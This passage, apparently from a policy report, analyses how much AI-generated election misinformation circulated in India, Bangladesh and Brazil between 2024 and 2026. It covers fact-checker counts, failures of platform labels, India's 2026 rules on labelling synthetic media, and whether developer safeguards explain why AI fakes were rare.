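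### What the unit received

By August 2024 the tipline, which accepted audio and video but not images, had received hundreds of different files. That is very few for an electorate of India's size, but the count includes only files that people both suspected and chose to forward.

Two descriptions of these files seem to conflict. According to Singh (2024), in *How is WhatsApp's tipline helping combat deepfakes in India*, most of the manipulated material was videos that used AI to change what well-known people said. A few days later, Raina said in Interaksyon's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* (2024) that most of what users had flagged was made with simple methods, not AI tools.

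The unit's definitions probably explain the difference. It uses "cheapfake" for material made with basic editing software, and Raina writes that many cheapfakes combined an AI voice with pictures not made by generative AI. A crudely edited old interview with a cloned voice could therefore count as AI in one summary and as a simple method in the other. Researchers who compare such totals across countries need to check which definition each fact-checker used.

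Itisaar's caseload was also smaller than expected. Vatsa had prepared for 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes and processed about 800 to 1,000 in three months.

Raina reports that after her unit alerted ElevenLabs to particular clips, the company banned a series of users who had generated voices to spread misinformation. The bans show that a developer can enforce its rules in India when someone there detects the violations. OpenAI also learned of the Rwandan network because someone else had detected it.

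### The Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh videos

The campaign's most prominent fakes imitated two Bollywood stars. In mid-April 2024, a 30-second video of Aamir Khan and a 41-second video of Ranveer Singh spread online. Both men seemed to say that Modi had broken his promises and mishandled the economy, and both clips ended with the symbol and slogan of the opposition Congress party. Singh had praised Modi in the original footage.

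The response was quick. Both actors said the videos were fake, and Khan registered a police case in Mumbai on 17 April against unnamed persons for impersonation and cheating, according to The Star's *Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries of AI meddling in India election* (2024). Voting began two days later. The Daily Star's *Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries* reported that Facebook, X and at least eight fact-checking websites called the videos altered or manipulated. Rebelo writes that critics also accused Congress of spreading them.

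This case was easy for the platforms because the victims were among the most famous people in India and could themselves deny saying the words. Less famous targets got less help. Days before Delhi voted on 25 May, audio of a fake phone call between Swati Maliwal, a member of parliament, and the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee spread on several platforms. One post on X had more than 91,600 views, and Rebelo saw no Community Notes (corrections written by X's users) on posts sharing the audio.

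Two other clips that week used cloned voices of Hindi news anchors to claim that an AAP candidate was ahead in the polls. Rebelo found that a Facebook page had spent about 4,500 to 5,000 rupees (roughly $55 to $60) promoting each clip. Meta had therefore taken money to show voters both fakes, in the same month that it approved Ekō's test advertisements.

When the Thomson Reuters Foundation checked Facebook for the Interaksyon article, it found that many debunked videos also carried the wrong warning or none. One doctored video showed Modi asking people to vote for a rival party. Meta had a label for altered media but had marked this video "Partly False", which could suggest to viewers that most of it was right. On X, misleading footage of the Congress president, Mallikarjun Kharge, had 43,000 views and no Community Note, although fact-checkers had debunked it. Rebelo said contributors often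 contradicted one another, so X never displayed many of their notes.

A platform's label on a clip did not necessarily remain when people shared the clip on WhatsApp. Kiran Garimella, who studies WhatsApp in India, said fact-checkers had already reviewed 40 percent of the viral material people were forwarding there.

A correct detector result could also mislead. The home minister, Amit Shah, called the doctored video of him on affirmative action a deepfake and blamed Congress, but someone had made it by cutting real footage. A detector that searched only for AI-generated content would correctly have found none, and a viewer might have taken that result as proof that Shah had said what the video showed.

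### The rules of February 2026

In March 2024, India's IT ministry asked platforms to mark synthetic media with labels or metadata, but the advisory had no statutory force. On 6 May, after two of the seven voting phases, the Election Commission ordered parties to remove any deepfake within three hours of learning about it (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Shukla noted that the order did not make clear what counted as notice. The order also bound only parties, so it did not cover anonymous accounts that favoured them.

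Binding rules took effect on 20 February 2026. Their main requirements for synthetic media that is otherwise lawful are:

- Large social media platforms must ask users to declare AI-generated content before they publish it.
- The platforms must check those declarations with automated tools, and display a label if either the user or the check identifies the content as synthetic.
- Pictures and videos must carry a prominent label, and audio must begin with a disclosure.
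- The file must carry permanent metadata, with an identifier that allows the authorities to trace the computer resource used to make it.
- Platforms must not let users remove the labels or the metadata.

Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns* (2026) quotes much of this from the official notification. The rules also cut the time platforms have to remove any unlawful content from 24–36 hours to two or three hours, according to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026).

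These rules go further than anything the companies promised in Munich, but they depend on the techniques that failed in 2024. A screenshot can remove metadata, and the rules seem to reflect this limit, since they require metadata only "to the extent technically feasible", in the words of Mondaq's *India's 2026 IT Rules on Synthetic Media*. The duties also apply to intermediaries, the services that stand between users, and a studio that runs a model on its own computer has no intermediary to add the metadata.

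The automated checks could also label genuine recordings as AI-generated. If a platform's detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of genuine recordings, it would mislabel 10,000 out of every million. A politician recorded taking a bribe could then cite the platform's label in his defence. A stricter threshold would prevent some of these errors but miss more of the fakes whose makers had lied in the declaration.

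The shorter deadline of three hours is often too little time for careful verification. Fact-checkers needed up to two days in 2024, and WITNESS's experts sometimes cannot reach a firm conclusion. A platform will therefore have to rely on its detector or on the word of whoever demanded the removal. If it expects a penalty for leaving a fake online but none for removing a genuine clip, it will tend to remove genuine clips along with fakes. But three hours is much closer to the speed at which a fake boycott message or a false poll spreads.

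Two AI-made photographs of Modi spread just before Assam and Kerala voted in state elections in April. BOOM could identify them as AI-made, presumably because Google's tools had left a watermark in them that survived being posted on X. But the pictures had already misled opposition politicians who had good reason to check them, even though Indian law now required a prominent label on such pictures.

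There seems to be no public count of the synthetic posts that platforms labelled or missed, or of the genuine videos they labelled by mistake. The two fakes of Modi were comparatively easy to identify, since BOOM would have had only a detector's estimate for a video from a tool that does not mark its output. A voter who received the photographs on WhatsApp could not have checked them through the tipline in 2024, because it accepted audio and video but not images.

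## How much AI content circulated, and whether safeguards explain it

Several groups tried to measure how much AI-generated political content circulated in 2024, and most found little. The groups counted different things, and none covered everything voters saw. Developers' safeguards are only one of several possible reasons for the low numbers.

### Meta's figure of less than 1 percent

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all fact-checked misinformation during the election periods. The figure covers all five countries, along with the United States, the European Union and several others. The ratings came from Meta's international fact-checking partners, according to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024).

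The comparison makes AI's share look smaller because Meta counted only political and social AI content but divided it by all fact-checked misinformation, which presumably included health rumours and scams. If a quarter of that misinformation was political, AI's share of the political part could have been nearly 4 percent. Clegg gave no totals or figures by country, so the share in Pakistan could have been higher than the average. The figure is also based on fact-checkers' ratings and does not account for how many people saw each fake.

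Clegg credited Meta's "existing policies and processes" with reducing the risk. He reported that Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Joe Biden and the two vice-presidential candidates in the month before the US vote. Some of those requests may have been jokes or repeats. He gave no such number for politicians outside the US, such as Narendra Modi, Prabowo Subianto or Claudia Sheinbaum.

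### Viral WhatsApp messages in India

Fact-checkers can't see private messages, but researchers can study those that users agree to share. *Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp* (Garimella, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) draws on tens of thousands of messages from hundreds of private groups in an Indian village. It classifies 604 items that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times". Much of this material concerned national politics, and it overwhelmingly favoured one party.

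Members of the same team also looked for generative AI in a larger collection, from more than 1,000 groups used by 400 people in three villages in central and northern India. They examined just over 2,000 viral items from August to October 2023 and identified fewer than a dozen, or less than 0.6 percent, as AI-made. Some of these were deceptive, such as pictures of futuristic buildings presented as real Indian projects. Others were memes, erotic videos or inspirational clips, so election fakes made up an even smaller share.

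This sample did not depend on what fact-checkers chose to examine, which makes it the best check on Meta's figure. But it ended about six months before India began voting, and volunteers from three villages do not represent the country. The researchers found no AI-written text, which may mean only that they could not recognise it. A study of viral messages would also miss the personalised phone calls that Indian parties made with cloned voices, because calls are not forwarded.

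### Lists of reported deepfakes

WIRED magazine kept a list of AI uses in the 2024 elections. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases on it in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, which included parodies, translated speeches and chatbot errors.

For the other 39, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or video editor. None would have cost more than a few hundred dollars. One supposed AI video had used a hired actor. The estimates are persuasive for a single fake, but they don't cover what a campaign would pay for a hundred versions in ten languages.

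The list of 78 cases includes only those that came to a journalist's attention, so it doesn't measure how common AI fakes were. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many cases may be missing. They point to a German Marshall Fund list, begun in September 2023, that has 133 entries.

*The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), draws on a larger database. It counted 215 incidents across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections, about four per country. Four fifths of the countries had at least one. Candidates and parties produced 25 percent of the incidents and foreign actors 20 percent, but 46 percent had no known source. For those, it is hard to tell which developer's tool produced the fake, let alone which safeguard failed.

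IPIE's sources described 69 percent of its incidents as harmful, while Kapoor and Narayanan judged half of their cases deceptive. Harm and deception are different categories, and IPIE (2025) built its database from media reports, which are more likely to cover a harmful fake than a candidate's dubbed speech. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes a similar gap in coverage in the United States, where the press concentrated on deepfakes of national politicians. Researchers there built their own archive partly to capture AI use in local races.

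### How a low share can hide many fakes

Suppose one million false posts circulate during a campaign, 50,000 of them made with AI. Fact-checkers review 2 percent of the ordinary posts, because an image search often reveals old footage, but only 0.3 percent of the AI ones.

| | Ordinary falsehoods | AI fakes | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circulation | 950,000 | 50,000 | 5% |
| Fact-checked | 19,000 | 150 | 0.8% |
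| Never fact-checked | 931,000 | 49,850 | 5.1% |

A company could truthfully report a share below 1 percent while nearly 50,000 AI fakes went unexamined. If fact-checkers reviewed 2 percent of both kinds, they would find the correct share of 5 percent, but 49,000 AI fakes would still go unexamined. The published share will be too high if fact-checkers find AI fakes more newsworthy than old photographs and so review a larger proportion of them.

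The language of a fake affects how likely it is to be fact-checked. The Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa searched Google's index of published fact-checks and found 1,294 that involved AI, in at least ten languages. *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that 427 were in English, 198 in Spanish and 111 in Portuguese. These numbers reflect where fact-checkers work as much as where fakes circulate. A fake in Sindhi is counted only if someone who understands Sindhi publishes a fact-check and Google indexes it.

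Few people do this work. The International Fact-Checking Network's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026) draws on survey responses from 141 organisations in 71 countries, or 77.5 percent of the network, which implies about 180 members worldwide. Meta has also begun to withdraw from the programme that paid many of them, starting in the United States in January 2025. *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026) reports that Meta had been the main source of income for Mongolia's fact-checking centre. If such groups shrink, the number of AI fakes they record could fall while the number in circulation rises.

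Garimella told Context that fact-checkers had covered 40 percent of the viral material on WhatsApp in India. If that is right, any count based on fact-checks would leave out the other 60 percent, whether true or false.

AI-written text is even harder to count. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), a study of American campaigns, identified 129 candidates who had reported spending on AI tools. Detectors found no AI content from 48 percent of them. Some may have used the tools only for internal work, so these may not all be detection failures. But only four had paid for tools that could make images or graphics, which suggests that most of the others were paying for help with text. The study found only one disclosure of AI use, which was on a website and did not specify the content it covered.

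### Why 2024 was calmer than feared

Frazier credits the developers' measures for the low number of deceptive fakes. The Munich Security Conference gives some credit to company rules and industry norms, along with sceptical voters and poor technology. If safeguards kept the numbers down, deceptive fakes should have been more common where protection was weaker. Protection was weak in much of the world. Most voice-cloning tools in the 2024 test copied politicians' voices, image generators accepted most prompts about Indian election fraud, and Indonesia voted before the companies had signed their accord. Yet observers in Indonesia, South Africa and Mexico reported few deceptive AI fakes.

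That is evidence against safeguards being the main explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because those countries also had fewer people looking for fakes. Some safeguards probably did reduce misuse, as ElevenLabs' small fee seems to have done in India.

Kapoor and Narayanan think that people who wanted to mislead voters had little need for AI. If so, simple edits should outnumber AI fakes even where AI tools are easy to get, and they did. In the counts they cite, these "cheap fakes" were seven times as common as AI content in the United States, about ten times as common as deepfakes for one Indian fact-checker, and more than 20 times as common in Bangladesh. In one Indian example, an editor cut the "not" from Rahul Gandhi's statement that Modi would not win, an edit that no AI developer's filter could have stopped.

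They also argue that false stories succeed mainly with people who already agree with them and who don't demand a polished fake. The WhatsApp study similarly argues that cheaper production gave the ruling BJP little extra advantage, because the party already had a large network for spreading messages on WhatsApp.

Daepp and colleagues dispute explanations based on quality, cost and distribution. The creators they studied in India and Taiwan made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, to limit their legal and reputational risks. This fits the Indian campaign's AI depictions of dancing politicians and dead leaders. On this account, courts and public opinion produced restraint that a developer might attribute to its own rules. But fear of exposure should deter anonymous creators less, and they may be responsible for many of the incidents for which IPIE found no source.

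The remaining explanation is poor measurement. If that were the main reason fact-checkers recorded so little AI content, a closer search should find far more. The WhatsApp sample was a closer search and turned up very little, so viral AI pictures and videos were probably rare in rural India in late 2023. No comparable search exists for text or for messages aimed at small groups. A closer search in Bangladesh two years later had a very different result.

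### Whether more fakes would have changed votes

The number of fakes in circulation does not show how many people changed their vote. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, argues that persuading voters is hard with any technology. It cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another American study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, and the campaign had a small effect on turnout.

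These results are a good reason to doubt that a few hundred deepfakes decided any national election in 2024. They are less useful for judging the fake boycott call in Pakistan. An advertisement has to change a voter's opinion of a candidate, but a supporter of Imran Khan who believed the recording could have stayed home out of loyalty to him. The review also covers only broadly democratic systems, and the Pakistani authorities had jailed the main opposition leader and shut down mobile services.

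### Bangladesh in 2026

Bangladesh voted on 12 February 2026, when video generators were much better than in 2024. Between 11 December and 20 February, nine fact-checking organisations debunked 1,185 separate political falsehoods, 528 of them directly about the election. About 12 percent of the election falsehoods involved AI, according to Raso's *2026 election misinformation trends*, and nearly seven in ten of those were videos. Across all the political falsehoods, the fact-checkers found 150 AI cases, or 13 percent.

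AI content had become more common. In 2024 there were more than 20 cheap fakes for each deepfake, which would put AI's share below 5 percent. In 2025 AI accounted for about one in ten of more than 4,000 Bangladeshi fact-checks, according to Asia News Network's *Misinformation in Bangladesh rose by 30 percent in 2025*, although the two counts used different categories.

Old methods still dominated, and more than half of the election falsehoods were graphic cards designed to look like they came from a news outlet. In the last 48 hours before polling, when false claims reached almost 48 a day, fact-checkers recorded only 11 AI cases. Raso suggests that short claims about cancellations and withdrawals were faster to produce than synthetic video. But some of the most direct deceptions used AI. On election day, fake videos showed two independent candidates withdrawing and asking people to vote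 for rivals.

Researchers at Dismislab, one of the nine fact-checking organisations, also looked for AI content directly. They monitored 21 Facebook pages and profiles that regularly posted it, along with the linked YouTube and TikTok accounts. Abrar and Islam's *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules* reports more than 800 AI videos in the first 15 days of January. All nine organisations together had recorded 150 AI cases in 72 days.

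The two counts are not directly comparable. Dismislab counted some videos more than once when they appeared on several platforms, and not all of them were about the election. Fact-checkers also count a false claim once, however many times people upload it. The main difference is probably in what the videos showed. Many featured invented shopkeepers, police officers and village women explaining whom they would vote for. An invented person's preference for a party is not a factual claim that a fact-checker can disprove, unlike a claim that a candidate has withdrawn.

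Viewers could still be misled. The Daily Star's *They look like voters. They’re AI* describes a clip, viewed more than 1.6 million times, in which an invented Hindu voter supported the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami. In another video, an old man in a market praised the rival BNP, and a commenter thanked "uncle" and urged others to vote for the party.

Platform labels failed to make most of these videos recognisable:

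| Platform | AI videos found | Without an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 576 | 60% |
| YouTube | 181 | 94% |
| TikTok | 50 | 100% |

Facebook's labels appeared only in its main app, so people who used a computer or the smaller Facebook Lite app did not see them. Blocking politicians' faces or voices would not have stopped the invented voters, because they did not imitate real people.

Another study of the election, reported in Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026), counted 72 AI cases that gained significant momentum. Researchers' counts were therefore 72, 150 or more than 800, depending on the definition. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2026) called the election "credible and competently managed". The many AI videos evidently did not prevent a sound vote, but observers' approval of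 how the election was run does not measure how the videos affected opinion.

### Brazil from 2024 to 2026

Lupa's own fact-checks in Brazil show a steeper rise. AI cases increased from 39 in 2024 to 159 in 2025, and from 4.6 to 25 percent of everything the agency checked, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). The share rose partly because Lupa did fewer checks overall; the percentages imply about 850 in 2024 and 640 in 2025. If the total had not fallen, 159 cases would have been 19 percent.

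Most of the AI cases Lupa checked in 2024 were scams. Only a third had an ideological slant, and these made up about 1.5 percent of all Lupa's checks, not far from Meta's worldwide figure. In 2025, which was not an election year in Brazil, almost 45 percent of the AI cases had an ideological slant. These made up about 11 percent of all checks, close to the share in Bangladesh.

Ahead of Brazil's 2026 election, Lupa and the university FAAP found at least 40 viral AI-made political videos and images between February and June, and detection tools often missed them, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026). By 2 October, two days before the first round, Lupa had analysed 920 items that used AI. Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026) reports that 554 of them were deepfakes.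 Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026) reports that AI was most often used to fake endorsements of candidates, in videos with millions of views.

The tracker had counted 1,423 AI posts by the eve of the runoff on 25 October, and 54 percent of them had no label, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). That unlabelled share was only slightly lower than on Facebook in Bangladesh, even though Brazilian law required labels on AI campaign material and the Bangladeshi videos fell mainly under the platforms' own rules. The samples are too different to measure the effect of the law. The tracker also counts only AI posts, so it can't show what share of Brazil's election misinformation involved AI.

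Lupa's worldwide search also found an increase, from 160 AI-related fact-checks in 2023 to 578 in 2025. Fact-checkers may have been looking harder for AI, but many were losing money, so extra effort is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

Better and cheaper tools are the most likely cause. People who had relied on old footage could now generate a convincing scene, as the cheap-fake explanation predicts. Developers had also relaxed some filters, and OpenAI and Google now allowed pictures of real people that they had previously blocked. That may have contributed to the fake endorsements in Brazil, but it can't explain the invented voters in Bangladesh, because the old filters would not have blocked them.

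The later evidence for Africa is much more limited. Complaints before South Africa's local elections in November 2026 were more than double the 2024 total, but there is no separate count of complaints about AI content, so the increase doesn't show how much more AI content there was.
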